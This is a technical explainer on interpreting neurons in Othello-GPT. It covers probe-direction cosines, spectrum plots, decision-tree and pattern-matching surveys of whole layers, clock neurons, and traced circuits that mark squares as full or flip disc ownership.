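A picture of cosines can look convincing even if most of the neuron's input comes from something unrelated to the board. Nanda therefore calculated how much of u lies in the subspace that the probe's directions span, and got 64%. Adding up the squared cosines would not be a safe way to calculate this share, because directions that overlap get counted twice. For example, take u = (1, 0) and the two directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The squared cosines are 1 and 0.36, which add up to 136% of u. Wong (2025), in *othello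 gpt 1*, avoids the problem by first replacing the directions with perpendicular ones that span the same subspace. If these form the columns of a matrix Q, the share is

‖Qᵀu‖² / ‖u‖²

L5N1393's 64% is well above the roughly 24% that a random vector would score. The board probe has 64 ownership directions and 60 emptiness directions, since the four centre squares are never empty, and together these span at most 124 of the stream's 512 dimensions. About a third of the squared length of the neuron's input weights still lies outside that span.

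### From weights to an AND gate

The imagined C2 neuron took three separate yes-or-no directions as input. Here ownership is a single coordinate, so a similar invented neuron for the C0 pattern needs both positive and negative weights. The emptiness coordinate of C0 is 1 if C0 is empty and 0 otherwise. The ownership coordinates of D1 and E2 are +1 for mine, −1 for theirs and 0 for empty. The neuron has a weight of 2 on the emptiness of C0, −2 on the ownership of D1, 2 on the ownership of E2, and a bias of −5. It therefore gets 2 if C0 is empty, another 2 if D1 is theirs, and another 2 if E2 is mine.

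| C0 | D1 | E2 | Weighted sum | With bias | After GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | theirs | mine | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| full | theirs | mine | 4 | −1 | −0.16 |
| empty | empty | mine | 4 | −1 | −0.16 |
| empty | mine | mine | 2 | −3 | 0.00 |
| empty | mine | theirs | −2 | −7 | 0.00 |

The full pattern gives a positive input, and all the other boards give −1 or less. The last row has the same discs as the first, but with the other player to move. If the three squares don't change for several moves, the neuron alternates between on and off each turn, as Nanda saw in L5N1393.

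The projection doesn't show the neuron's bias, which matters as much as its weights. With the same weights and a bias of −3, the neuron would be active whenever any two conditions held and the third square was neutral, for example if D1 was empty. Its cosines with the probe's directions would be the same. So the weights can indicate which squares affect a neuron and in which state, but not whether all the conditions must hold at once. A researcher has to look at the neuron's activations across many boards to find that out.

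A neuron this narrow covers very little of the game. If E2 is also theirs and the next square along the diagonal, F3, is mine, C0 is still legal, but the invented neuron is inactive. An 8×8 board has 960 lines that can make a move legal, counting every playable square, direction and length of run, and in 304 of them the player traps a single disc. Nanda saw this large number of similar cases as a reason to expect superposition, though 960 is fewer than the 2,048 neurons in one layer.

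### The spectrum plot

A spectrum plot tests a proposed reading on the whole range of a neuron's activations instead of only the strongest. The researcher states the reading as a rule that a program can check, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine". The program then labels many boards as having the pattern or not, and the researcher draws one histogram of the neuron's activation for each group. If the neuron responds to the pattern and nothing else, the two histograms should hardly overlap. Othello suits this method because a few lines of code can check the rule on any board. For a language model neuron that seems to respond to sarcasm, someone would have to label the texts.

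For L5N1393, almost all the high activations came from boards with the pattern. But Nanda also found many boards where the pattern was present and the activation was negative. GELU never outputs less than about −0.17, so the neuron was practically off on those boards. As a detector of the pattern, L5N1393 therefore has high precision at a high threshold but limited recall.

Nanda guessed that the neuron may respond to a single, narrower feature, with an extra condition still to be found. For example, suppose the invented gate had a fourth input weight of −2, on a feature whose coordinate is 1 when present. On a board with both the pattern and this feature, the input would be −1 instead of 1, and the neuron would stay off. The feature could be another square or something outside the board probe, where about a third of the weights of L5N1393 lie. Interference from many small overlaps, rather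 than a missing condition, might also keep the neuron off.

Spectrum plots can also mislead. Nanda scaled each histogram to add up to 100%, which makes a rare pattern visible but hides how rare it is. Suppose 200 of 10,000 boards have the pattern and the neuron is highly active on half of them, compared with 1% of the rest. The histograms would look well separated, even though the neuron would be highly active on 100 boards with the pattern and 98 without it, a precision of just over one half. A second meaning that is rare enough could look like noise or never turn up in the sample. There is also no agreed limit on how much the histograms can overlap before a neuron stops counting as specific to one thing. Nanda suggests asking whether the low-level activations help the network predict moves, which a histogram can't show.

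### What the neuron adds to the stream

The network's final linear map has one vector for each playable square, here called the square's move vector. The square's score is the dot product of its move vector with the stream. The dot product of a neuron's output weights v with each move vector shows which moves the neuron promotes directly.

L5N1393 strongly raised the score of C0, as expected, but it also slightly raised the score of D1. The increase for D1 is odd because D1 holds an opponent's disc whenever the pattern is present, so it can't be a legal move. Nanda treated this as a conflict with the simple reading. The neuron might serve a second function in positions where D1 is empty and a legal move, but the spectrum plot makes this less likely because nearly all the high activations occur when D1 is occupied.

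The extra push toward D1 may be harmless. In the games Nanda looked at, legal moves had log-probabilities around −2 and illegal ones around −11, so the network gave an illegal move a probability about 8,000 times lower than a legal one. A small increase for D1 would hardly change the network's predictions, and removing it would barely lower the training loss. If the move vectors of C0 and D1 overlap, a neuron that promotes C0 will also promote D1 a little. This explanation is untested, and later layers could also cancel the effect.

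### Neurons that seemed to mark empty squares

Overlap between directions caused a clearer misreading of neurons in layer 4. Nanda took the layer 4 neurons whose activations varied most and compared their output weights with the probe's emptiness directions. Each neuron's output seemed to mark one particular square as empty. The pattern looked clear enough that Nanda included it in a draft of the write-up.

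Nanda then realised that such neurons were unnecessary so late in the network, since a single attention step can collect the played moves. Nanda and colleagues later confirmed this from the weights. For each of the 60 playable squares, they calculated the vector that the first layer's attention heads write when that move has been played, and compared it with the probe's vector for "empty". For the best-matching head, the cosine averaged −0.862 over the squares, which means the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions and "empty" is close to the negative of "played".

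The outputs of the layer-4 neurons matched the move vectors, with cosines of about 0.8 to 0.9, better than they matched the emptiness directions. The neurons were apparently helping to predict legal moves. They had looked like detectors of empty squares because the two sets of directions overlap. Nanda had trained the probe on the stream after layer 6, where a high score for a move is already good evidence that its square is empty, and the probe had probably learned to use that evidence. The network itself may also use the emptiness directions to raise the scores of moves, in which case the overlap isn't just a by-product of the probe's training.

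It is easy to mistake a neuron that writes a square's move vector for one that writes its emptiness direction, because the two directions can be similar. If they have a cosine of 0.6, a neuron that writes exactly along the move vector will also have a cosine of 0.6 with the emptiness direction. Unrelated directions in 512 dimensions would almost never have a cosine that high, so there seems to be little reason to look further. The better match shows up only when the neuron is also compared with the move vector.

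The strongest activations wouldn't necessarily have corrected the error. For many layer-4 neurons, Nanda found that one square was usually empty in the 1% of positions that activated the neuron most, while some of its neighbours were occupied. That fits a detector of empty squares, but a square where a move is legal also looks like this. Nanda argues that a reading is more credible when several rough methods agree on it. This is reasonable when the methods' errors are independent, but here they aren't, because a legal square is always empty and the weights and activations both pick up that correlation.

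Wong found the same kind of overlap in the 6×6 network, where it extended to neighbouring squares. The move vector for a corner overlapped with the directions for the corner being empty, the next square on the diagonal being theirs, and the one after that being mine. A neuron that promotes a move will therefore also shift a board probe's output for nearby squares, even if it plays no part in computing their state. Wong suggests that the probes become less accurate after the middle of layer 5 because the network adds more and more information about moves to the residual stream.

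### How much a cosine of 0.2 means

Many neurons match the board with cosines far below 0.8. Nanda thought that some layer-3 neurons had striking output patterns on the ownership board, but their cosines were only about 0.3. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained their own eight-layer Othello network, which had a 512-dimensional stream, and trained a linear probe for each layer. For each square, they counted all the neurons whose weights had a cosine above 0.2 with the probe's "my colour" vector. The counts showed no clear structure across the board and were similar for input and output weights.

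Whether 0.2 is a high bar depends on how often it occurs by chance. The cosine between two random directions in 512 dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of

1/√512 ≈ 0.044

so 0.2 is about 4.5 standard deviations above the average. The probability of exceeding it is roughly 2.5 in a million. One layer has 2,048 neurons, and with 64 squares that makes 131,072 pairs. The expected number of chance matches is

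131,072 × 0.0000025 ≈ 0.3

per layer, or fewer than three in the whole network. By this standard, nearly every neuron that Du and colleagues counted has a real relationship with the probe.

But trained weights differ from random directions because neurons and probes both tend to use the most informative parts of the stream, which may occupy far fewer than 512 dimensions. If both were confined to the same 100 dimensions, the standard deviation would be 0.1, and about 3,000 pairs per layer would pass the threshold by chance. A fairer baseline would use directions with the same statistics as the probe's but no connection to the board, such as those from a probe trained on shuffled labels.

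Even a real match at a cosine of 0.2 would be weak, because the direction would account for only 4% (0.2 squared) of the squared length of the neuron's weights. If the squares' directions were perpendicular, a neuron could have a cosine of 0.2 with as many as 25 of them, which would hardly make it selective. The invented AND gate, by contrast, has a cosine of 0.58 with each of its three conditions. That cosine would still be 0.46 if only 64% of the gate's input weights lay in the board subspace, as with L5N1393.

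The threshold also applies only to positive matches with "my colour", so a neuron that fires only when E2 is mine and D1 is theirs would normally count towards E2 but not D1. Du and colleagues' counts therefore show roughly where a layer's weights align with one side's discs. They can't distinguish a layer of sharp pattern detectors from one in which every neuron responds slightly to many squares.

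## Surveys of all the neurons in Othello-GPT

A large sample of activations can show whether a layer contains sharp pattern detectors, because the exact board behind each activation is known. Two studies used such samples to score whole layers of Othello-GPT. Lin and colleagues compared the neurons with a fixed list of board patterns. Singh and colleagues used an algorithm to search for the rule that best fit each neuron.

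### Matching neurons to groups of patterns

Lin and colleagues ran the network on 60,000 boards and looked for groups of board patterns that each neuron detected. They found 610 neurons, about 4% of the network's total, that matched a group with an F1 score above 0.99. Most were in the second half of the network, where they made up 7% of the neurons. L5N1393 would probably fail this strict standard, because Nanda found many boards where its pattern was present and the neuron was off.

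They scored groups of patterns because one neuron can respond to several lines. For example, a neuron might be on whenever C0 is legal along the diagonal through D1 and E2 or along the row through C1 and C2. If 300 boards have the diagonal pattern and 300 others have the row pattern, the neuron is on for exactly these 600. Its recall for the diagonal pattern alone is 1, but its precision is only 0.5, so its F1 score is 0.67. The score for the row pattern is the same, but the score for the union, "diagonal or row", is 1. A survey that tested one pattern at a time would have rejected this neuron even though it follows an exact rule.

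A large enough union of patterns is true of almost any board, because Othello players nearly always have a legal move and so nearly every board contains at least one of the patterns. Lin and colleagues found neurons with a non-zero activation on every move of every game. These neurons were perfect classifiers for the union of all patterns, but knowing that one is on reveals nothing about the board. To exclude them, Lin and colleagues accepted a union only if all its patterns made the same move legal.

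A neuron that passes this filter may still detect anything from a single line to whether C0 is legal by any line. Each playable square has 15 to 18 lines, and the corners have the most.

Lin and colleagues also measured how many of the 1,036 patterns on the board have a matching neuron. The neurons in layers 4 to 6 that passed the strict test covered 75.2% of the patterns. When Lin and colleagues lowered the threshold to an F1 score of 0.9 and dropped the restriction on which neurons to include, coverage rose to 90.6%.

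These percentages may understate the coverage. Of the 1,036 lines, only 960 can make a move legal (see the previous section). The other 76 are for moves on the four centre squares, which are full from the start, so those patterns never occur and no neuron can detect them. If Lin and colleagues divided by all 1,036, the highest possible coverage was 92.7%, and their neurons covered about 81% and 98% of the 960 usable lines.

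Coverage can be high without each line having its own detector, because a pattern counts as covered if at least one neuron's union includes it. A network with 60 neurons, each on exactly when one particular square is legal, would reach full coverage without distinguishing any line from any other. Othello-GPT has about ten of the strict pattern neurons per playable square, for an average of 16 lines, so its neurons could divide the lines more finely. Ablation gives better evidence that they do. Singh and colleagues found that removing the neurons for one line harmed moves along that line more than moves along another line to the same square.

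### Fitting a decision tree to every neuron

Searching with a list of patterns can only find neurons that match a pattern on the list. Singh and colleagues instead used an algorithm that selected from 320 yes-or-no facts about each board. Each of the 64 squares had five facts, three for its state, one for whether the latest move was on that square, and one for whether that move flipped its disc.

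A decision tree checks one fact at a time, and each result determines which fact it checks next. These trees could make at most four checks in a row, which allows up to 16 endpoints. At each endpoint, the tree predicts the neuron's average activation over the training boards that reach it. Singh and colleagues used 6,000 games and required at least 50 boards at every endpoint. In a separate test, training on up to 30,000 games barely increased the number of neurons that the trees could explain.

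Here is an invented tree for a neuron that responds to the diagonal running from C0 through D1, E2 and F3.

| Answers along the path | Average activation |
|---|---|
| C0 is not empty | 0.0 |
| C0 is empty, D1 is not theirs | 0.0 |
| C0 is empty, D1 is theirs, E2 is not theirs, E2 is empty | 0.1 |
| C0 is empty, D1 is theirs, E2 is not theirs, E2 is not empty | 1.6 |
| C0 is empty, D1 is theirs, E2 is theirs, F3 is mine | 1.2 |
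| C0 is empty, D1 is theirs, E2 is theirs, F3 is not mine | 0.1 |

To turn the tree into a rule, Singh and colleagues first sort the endpoints into "on" and "off". They use Otsu's method, which places the dividing line so that the values within each group vary as little as possible. Here the endpoints with averages of 1.6 and 1.2 are on. Each path to an "on" endpoint is an AND of its answers, and the whole rule is an OR of these paths. The last step is to tidy the wording. A disc on E2 that is not theirs, on a square that is not empty, must be mine. The result is

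(C0 empty AND D1 theirs AND E2 mine) OR (C0 empty AND D1 theirs AND E2 theirs AND F3 mine).

Both halves are board patterns that make C0 a legal move. Singh and colleagues built a tool for the reverse process. A user enters a condition, such as the first half of this rule, and the tool lists the neurons whose rules are true under that condition.

In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). Layers 5 and 6 had the most neurons that rules described well. Singh and colleagues also fitted trees to the board as decoded from the network by linear probes, and these did about as well as trees fitted to the true board. This is consistent with the neurons taking their input from the shared board, but it is weak evidence because the probes are over 99% accurate, so the two sets of inputs were almost the same.

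The counts of 913 and 610 use very different cutoffs, so the 913 is not an update of the earlier 610. For a neuron that is simply on or off and is rarely on, R² is roughly precision times recall. An R² of 0.7 then corresponds to an F1 score of about 0.84, while an F1 score of 0.99 corresponds to an R² of about 0.98, so many of the 913 neurons may follow their rules only loosely.

### Why trees did better than weighted sums

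Singh and colleagues tried two simpler methods on the same 320 facts. One was lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. Lasso had lower R² scores than the trees, which makes sense if the neurons act as AND gates.

Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when three conditions all hold and 0 otherwise. Each condition holds on half of the boards, independently of the others. The neuron is then on for one board in eight, so its variance is 1/8 × 7/8 = 7/64. A linear regression can explain 1/64 of variance with each condition, or 3/64 in total, so its R² is at most 3/7, or about 0.43. A decision tree that tests all three conditions predicts the neuron perfectly. On real boards, the conditions are neither independent nor evenly split, but linear regression has the same limitation.

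The other method was RIPPER, an older algorithm that learns a series of AND rules for a yes-or-no outcome. For this comparison, Singh and colleagues counted a neuron as on when its activation exceeded a tenth of its maximum. RIPPER's F1 scores were lower than those of the trees. It can express the same kind of rule, so the difference presumably comes from how it searches for and prunes rules.

A tree might predict a neuron well by using squares that correlate with the ones the neuron reads. To check for this, Singh and colleagues listed the facts whose probe directions stood out in the neuron's input weights, by more than two standard deviations from the mean, and measured how many of them were among the most important facts in the tree. For example, if the weights point to C0 empty, D1 theirs and E2 mine, and the tree relies on C0 empty, D1 theirs and F3 mine, the tree includes two of the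 three. The trees scored higher than both simpler methods on this measure and on a version that penalises extra facts.

### The other half of layer 5

Singh and colleagues suggest that the neurons below the cutoff probably take part in more distributed computations, or in ones that don't follow rules. They acknowledge that their trees may also miss long AND conditions and continuous quantities, and that a single neuron may be the wrong unit to study if a group of neurons or attention heads performs a computation together. They note that their method doesn't cover how the network keeps track of flipped discs, which Maar (2025) examined in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*.

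Many rules don't fit in a tree limited to four questions. A line with three opposing discs involves five squares, and 428 of the 960 lines are at least that long. These long lines are less common in play, since every disc between the ends has to be the opponent's, but no tree can give a complete rule for a neuron that detects one. Neurons that detect several short lines have the same problem. After checking C0, D1 and E2, a tree has one question left, and a line in another direction needs two. The imaginary neuron for "diagonal or row" has a perfect F1 score against the union, but no tree of this size can describe it fully. A poor fit is therefore weak evidence that a neuron's computation is distributed.

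Superposition is another possible explanation. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, attributes the raw neurons' limited scores to it, because features from a sparse dictionary often reached F1 scores above 0.99. But Zhang used a 6×6 board, about 700 input facts and trees of up to ten levels, so the two studies differ in other ways too.

### Clock neurons

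A neuron can also fit a rule about squares without using any information from the board. Some neurons respond mainly to the move number. Lin and colleagues call these "clock neurons" and give neuron 18 in layer 0 as their example. Clock neurons seem to get the move number from a vector that the network adds to each token to mark its place in the game.

The move number helps predict legal moves because edge and corner squares are rarely playable early in the game. Lin and colleagues think clock neurons raise or lower the scores of moves according to the stage of the game, but they didn't work out how the network uses them.

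Because edge squares fill late, a clock neuron can score well as a detector of whether an edge square is full. For example, a hypothetical neuron might be off up to move 40 and on afterwards, while an edge square might be full on 10% of the earlier boards and 80% of the later ones. In a sample of 6,000 boards, the counts would be as follows.

| Stage of the game | Neuron | Square full | Square empty |
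|---|---|---|---|
| Up to move 40 | off | 400 | 3,600 |
| After move 40 | on | 1,600 | 400 |

The neuron is on for 2,000 boards and the square is full on 1,600 of them, so the neuron's precision as a detector of a full square is 0.8. Its recall and F1 score are also 0.8, even though the square has no effect on the neuron.

A decision tree can make the illusion stronger by combining squares. If four edge squares fill at these rates, independently within each stage, a tree that uses all four reaches an R² of 0.86. Its rule would be "at least two of these four edge squares are full". This neuron would pass Singh and colleagues' cutoff of 0.7, but the tree couldn't have found the true explanation, because their 320 facts don't include the move number. Some of the 913 neurons in layer 5 could be clocks of this kind. The 610 pattern neurons are much less likely to be clocks, because a given move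 can become legal and illegal again several times late in a game, and a clock can't match those changes closely enough to score 0.99.

Comparing boards at the same move number shows that the neuron tracks the move number rather than whether the square is occupied. After move 40, the neuron is on for all 2,000 boards, including the 400 where the square is empty.

For a survey of thousands of neurons, a single number is more practical. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading any probe score against a floor, which is what some simple input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is the most that the full input could predict. The same idea works for predicting a neuron from the board. The simple input is the move number, and the ceiling is 1 because the list of moves completely determines the activation. If the move number alone gives an R² of 0.70, and the move number and the squares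 together give 0.76, then the squares account for

(0.76 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.2

of the variance that the clock left unexplained. An R² of 0.76 sounds like a good description of a square-selective neuron, but 0.2 doesn't.

Lasso could also help identify clock neurons, which track the number of moves played. Each move fills one square, so the number of empty squares gives the number of moves. Lasso can calculate this exactly with a weighted sum over all the squares, while a decision tree with four questions can only estimate it. If lasso predicts a neuron better than a tree does, the neuron may well be a clock.

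Giving the algorithm information about the stage of the game helps, but doesn't always solve the problem. Zhang included the game phase and the number of discs among the inputs. For one sparse-dictionary feature, the tree still produced the rule that all four corners and three of the edges were full, with an F1 score of 0.993. In the game that Zhang traced, this feature was active only after the 32nd and last move. At that point almost every square is full, so many rules naming other squares would have fit equally well. For another feature, the tree produced a more natural rule, "at least 28 discs and fewer than three legal moves". That feature's activation rose from 0.9 after move 27 to 11.0 after move 32.

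### Single squares and separate rules

Neither survey counted neurons that detect the owner of one square. Every pattern on Lin and colleagues' list involves at least three squares. A tree could in principle test only whether C3 is "theirs", but the total of 913 covers rules of every kind. Singh and colleagues think that layers 0 to 4, where one would look for ownership detectors, mostly build the board in a distributed way.

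The single-square neurons identified so far respond to a move being played on their square. According to the working note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, layer 0 has one neuron for each of the 60 playable squares that is active only when a player has just moved there. For B3 it is neuron 1442, and for B5 it is neuron 1198. The search started with a single game and selected, for each move, the neuron that contributed most to marking the played square as full, requiring a contribution more than 100 times the layer's average. The same neurons responded to the same squares in the 20 games checked by hand. Because these neurons become inactive on the next move, they can't store what the square holds.

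Singh and colleagues also found neurons that are active when the latest move flipped the disc on G2. The two with the highest F1 scores wrote "G2 is theirs" into the residual stream, as one might expect, since the flipped disc belongs to the opponent of the player to move. The next two wrote something else related to G2, so knowing precisely when a neuron is active is not enough to determine what it does.

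The pattern neurons are also evidence about whether the network has one general rule for legal moves or a separate rule for each square. Lin and colleagues kept only neurons tied to one move, so their search would have excluded any neuron that applied the same rule on several squares. The evidence for separate rules is that the neurons they kept already cover most of the patterns.

The architecture makes this arrangement hard to avoid, because a neuron's input and output weights are the same on every board. A neuron that detects the diagonal pattern for C0 and raises the score of C0 can't also detect the same pattern one column over and raise the score of C1 instead. According to one reply to Lin and colleagues' post, a general rule may also need no fewer parts than a separate rule for each square, because the network has to check every square on every move and would have to apply the general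 rule all over the board in parallel.

A long list of local checks may still come from a simple algorithm. Another reply compares the network to a short program with nested loops that has been converted to run in parallel, so that each part makes one small test and the loops are no longer visible. The 960 lines also have a short description, because an empty square, a direction and a length specify each one. Lin and colleagues' best guess is that the network has learned only a collection of independent rules, but they couldn't rule out that it also uses a more compact algorithm.

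## Tracing how Othello neurons build the board representation

L5N1393 and the other pattern neurons read the board state from the residual stream, so earlier parts of the network must write it there. Nanda describes the probe as a checkpoint between the many early circuits that compute one board representation and the many later circuits that use it. Because the probe's directions have known meanings, a researcher can start with its output for one square and trace back to the components that produced it.

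### Splitting a probe's reading into contributions

The stream is a sum, so a linear reading of it is a sum as well. If p is the probe's direction for a statement such as "C4 is mine", then

p · x = p · e + Σ p · h + Σ a (p · v) + constant

Here e is the embedding, the vector that the stream starts with at the latest move. The first sum covers the output h of every attention head up to the layer where the probe is applied. The second covers every neuron up to that layer, with activation a and output weights v. The constant contains the bias terms.

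The weights fix p · v, while a changes from board to board. A neuron affects the reading only when neither value is close to zero.

A head's contribution splits further, into one term for each move so far:

p · h = Σ Aₖ (p · W xₖ)

where xₖ is the stream at move k, Aₖ is the head's attention weight on that move, and W is a fixed matrix. These sums show which components wrote the reading, but not why a neuron was active. To find that out, a researcher can repeat the calculation with the neuron's input weights u in place of p.

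### How the network marks a square as full

The embedding represents only the latest move, so the probe that separates empty from occupied squares is 76.8% accurate until the first attention heads copy in the earlier moves. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* traces this change for square B3 in a game where B3 was the 30th move.

At move 30, the representation of "B3 is full" comes mostly from the embedding and from neuron 1442 in layer 0 (L0N1442), which detects moves to B3. This neuron gets nearly all its input from the embedding and very little from attention. At move 31, the embedding represents a different square and L0N1442 is inactive, so the information that B3 is full has to come from attention.

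Head 2 in layer 0 (head 0.2) attends mostly to the preceding move. Splitting its contribution by move shows that at move 31, almost all of the "B3 is full" signal comes from move 30. Head 0.3 does the same for a square filled two moves earlier. The note's author checked both heads in several games, but only conjectured how the network handles older moves. Heads 0.0 and 0.7 spread their attention over all earlier moves by the player who didn't make the latest move, and head 0.6 over earlier moves by the player who did. Together, these three heads could supply the information about older moves.

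Other results support this conjecture. Nanda and colleagues list heads 1, 3 and 8 as attending to one player's moves and heads 4 and 7 as attending to the other's. They must be counting from 1, because a layer has eight heads. Counting from 0, these are heads 0, 2 and 7 and heads 3 and 6, the same two groups as in the note. They also replaced the move A4 with another move in 4,569 partial games, and found that different heads changed the probe's reading of A4 depending on which player had played there.

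So a square's own neuron helps mark it as full for only one move, and after that, attention heads shared by all the squares do the marking. The note's author couldn't see what the network gains from the 60 detectors, since the embedding could point along the "full" direction without them. The author suggested the network may simply have spare capacity.

### A rule for one column

Ownership is harder to track because discs flip. Garg tested a baseline that is told which player placed each disc but does not simulate flips. It labelled about 81% of squares correctly as mine, theirs or empty, compared with 99% for the linear probe. Labelling most of the remaining 19% correctly therefore depends on computing flips.

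*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* follows one such computation, for C4 just after a player has taken A4. (A4 is on the top edge, and B4, C4 and D4 lie below it.) The player who has just moved counts as "theirs". After layer 0, the probe gave "mine" and "theirs" about equal probability for C4, and after layer 1 it correctly gave "theirs". The contributions along the "C4 is mine" direction were as follows.

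| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Everything up to the end of layer 0 | −0.0653 |
| Attention in layer 1 | +0.1932 |
| MLP in layer 1 | −0.7668 |
| Total | −0.6389 |

The attention heads shifted the representation in the wrong direction, but the MLP outweighed them. One neuron, L1N421, supplied about 37% of the change. Its output weights move B4, C4 and D4 away from "mine" together. L1N1845 and L1N865, which also affect several squares below A4, supplied another 30%.

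L1N421's input was 3.54 before its bias. The embedding contributed 0.998, layer 0 attention 1.504, and the layer 0 MLP 1.121, while layer 1 attention subtracted 0.081. Most of the MLP's contribution came from L0N260, the move detector for A4. The embedding and the MLP together supplied 60% of the input. Since 60% of 37% is 22%, the simple rule "A4 was the latest move, so the column below is theirs" accounts for only about a fifth to a quarter of the change at C4.

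The full rule has two more conditions. In 50 sample games, L1N421 was active almost every time a player took A4. It was inactive in exactly six games, and in each of those B4 or C4 was still empty. The rule therefore appears to be:

A4 was the latest move AND B4 is full AND C4 is full → push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

These conditions make sense because a capture down the column needs at least one disc to flip and another to close the line, so B4 and C4 must both be occupied. D4 is one of the four centre squares and is never empty, so the rule doesn't need to check it.

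### The gate on L1N421

The note explains the B4 condition by comparing this game with another in which a player took A4 while B4 was empty. In that second game, L1N421's input was only 0.48. L0N260 still raised it, but another layer 0 neuron, L0N377, lowered it by more. L0N377 was active in exactly the five sample games where A4 came before B4.

L0N377 gets a positive input from the embedding of A4. If B4 has already been played, heads 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 send it a large negative input from that move. The neuron therefore activates when A4 is the current move and B4 has not yet been played, and when active it suppresses L1N421. The attention weights of these heads hardly change between games, so their input to L0N377 depends mostly on whether B4 is among the moves they attend to.

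L0N377 is probably only part of the gate. Between the two games, the contribution of layer 0's MLP to L1N421 fell from 1.121 to −0.58, a little over half of the total drop. Most of the rest came from layer 0's attention, whose direct contribution fell from 1.504 to 0.20. The heads may therefore act on L1N421 directly as well as through L0N377, though the two games also differ in other ways. The author didn't trace how the network checks C4.

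### When the rule is wrong

A move at A4 doesn't necessarily capture discs down the column when the two squares below it are occupied. It may instead have captured discs along the top row or a diagonal, leaving B4 or C4 as "mine". L1N421 is still active in these cases and pushes the representation of those squares in the wrong direction. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes this circuit as one for the flanking rule, which requires a move to trap discs between two of the mover's own, but L1N421 doesn't detect whether the discs are trapped.

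The rule was wrong in seven of the 50 games. If all 50 included the move A4, the neuron was active in 44 of them and correct about both B4 and C4 in 37 of those 44 (84%). The table shows the probe's reading after each layer for the squares that should have been "mine". A reading counts as unclear if neither owner has a probability above 0.8.

| Game | Square | "Theirs" after | Unclear after | "Mine" from |
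|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | C4 | layer 1 | layer 2 | layer 3 |
| 12 | C4 | layer 2 | layer 3 | layer 4 |
| 23 | B4 and C4 | layer 2 | layer 3 | layer 4 |
| 26 | B4 | layer 0 | layers 1–2 | layer 3 |
| 26 | C4 | never | layers 0–2 | layer 3 |
| 32 | C4 | never | layers 0–2 | layer 3 |
| 39 | C4 | layer 0 | layers 1–2 | layer 3 |
| 47 | C4 | never | layer 0 | layer 1 |

Every reading was correct by layer 4. L1N421 can't be the only source of the errors, because two squares already read "theirs" after layer 0, before that neuron could act. In game 47, C4 read "mine" right after layer 1, so other components in the first two layers must have outweighed L1N421.

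An invented example shows how such a correction can work. Let s be the probe's score for "C4 is mine" minus its score for "C4 is theirs". If we ignore "empty", the probability of "mine" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose A4 captured discs only along the top row, so C4 is still mine.

| Component | a | p · v | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in layer 0 | | | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| Heads in layer 1 | | | +0.6 | 1.0 |
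| Column neuron in layer 1 | 1.5 | −2.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| Heads in layer 2 | | | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| A neuron in layer 2 | 0.8 | +1.5 | +1.2 | 0.4 |
| A neuron in layer 3 | 1.6 | +1.5 | +2.4 | 2.8 |
| Another neuron in layer 3 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 2.4 |

After layer 1, the probability of "theirs" is 0.88. After layer 2 the reading is unclear, with "mine" at 0.60, and after layer 3 "mine" reaches 0.92. This is the same sequence as in game 4. The column neuron's −3.0 is still in the residual stream at the end, but later contributions outweigh it.

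### Copying colours from earlier moves

Some of the correcting contributions probably come from attention. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar proposes that heads copy each square's colour from earlier moves through a "Previous Color Circuit". Most heads attend mainly to one player's moves, which helps because "mine" and "theirs" swap at every turn. A head can copy the label unchanged from an even number of moves back, but has to reverse it from an odd number.

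The attention weights are almost the same in every game and usually decrease for older moves. A head therefore computes something like a weighted average of a square's past colours. Moves that flipped the disc count for more, because the "flipped" direction has the largest effect on the colour the head writes. The result is roughly the colour the disc had after its last flip.

In one of Maar's examples, the model represented D3 as "theirs" before the attention step in layer 1. The attention heads changed this to "mine", possibly because D3 had flipped three moves earlier. That was the right colour until the latest move, which flipped D3 again. A neuron in the same layer, L1N1411, then added "D3 is flipped" and "D3 is theirs" to the representation.

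Maar tested the copying idea on 64,000 games by keeping only the average stream and the parts of the stream along the "flipped", "mine" and "theirs" directions, then passing these through the attention layers. On full squares, the probe read the same owner from this reduced output as from the real attention output 81.8% of the time, compared with 76.8% using the "flipped" directions alone. Agreement reached 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square. Maar regards the circuit as a rough approximation, which seems fair, since guessing between two owners would agree about half the time.

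A similar mechanism appears in a smaller network with six layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) traced connections between sparse dictionary features instead of single neurons. In one example, attention assembled the state of six squares from information stored at three moves, using one head for each player's moves and reversing the label where necessary. In another, an early MLP acted as an AND gate that combined three consecutive moves along one line and marked the middle disc as flipped.

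He and colleagues also suggest that attention unavoidably brings in outdated board states, which newer information usually offsets. They speculate that the network makes wrong moves when the newer information does not offset them. The examples were selected, and the three largest contributions in the first example made up only a small part of the total, though most of the other contributions had the same or a similar meaning.

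### A failed test of flipping neurons

L1N1411 seems to detect flips along one diagonal. Its weights suggest that it is active when a player has just played F5, G6 or H7 and the discs between that square and C2, which is already "theirs", have to flip. Maar generalised this into a set of rules, each specifying a closing disc that is "theirs", a direction, and a run of one to six "mine" discs to flip. The rules cover the same 960 lines that make moves legal, but apply after the move has been played.

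Maar assigned a neuron to a rule if its average activation was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied than when it didn't. Most rules got few or no neurons, but some got very many, especially in later layers. For each move, Maar then fixed every neuron at its average activation, except those assigned to the rules that applied, and checked whether the probe's "flipped" readings still changed as they had in the intact network. This method worked no better than fixing all the neurons, except in later layers, where many neurons were left unfixed. It did work for the L1N1411 example.

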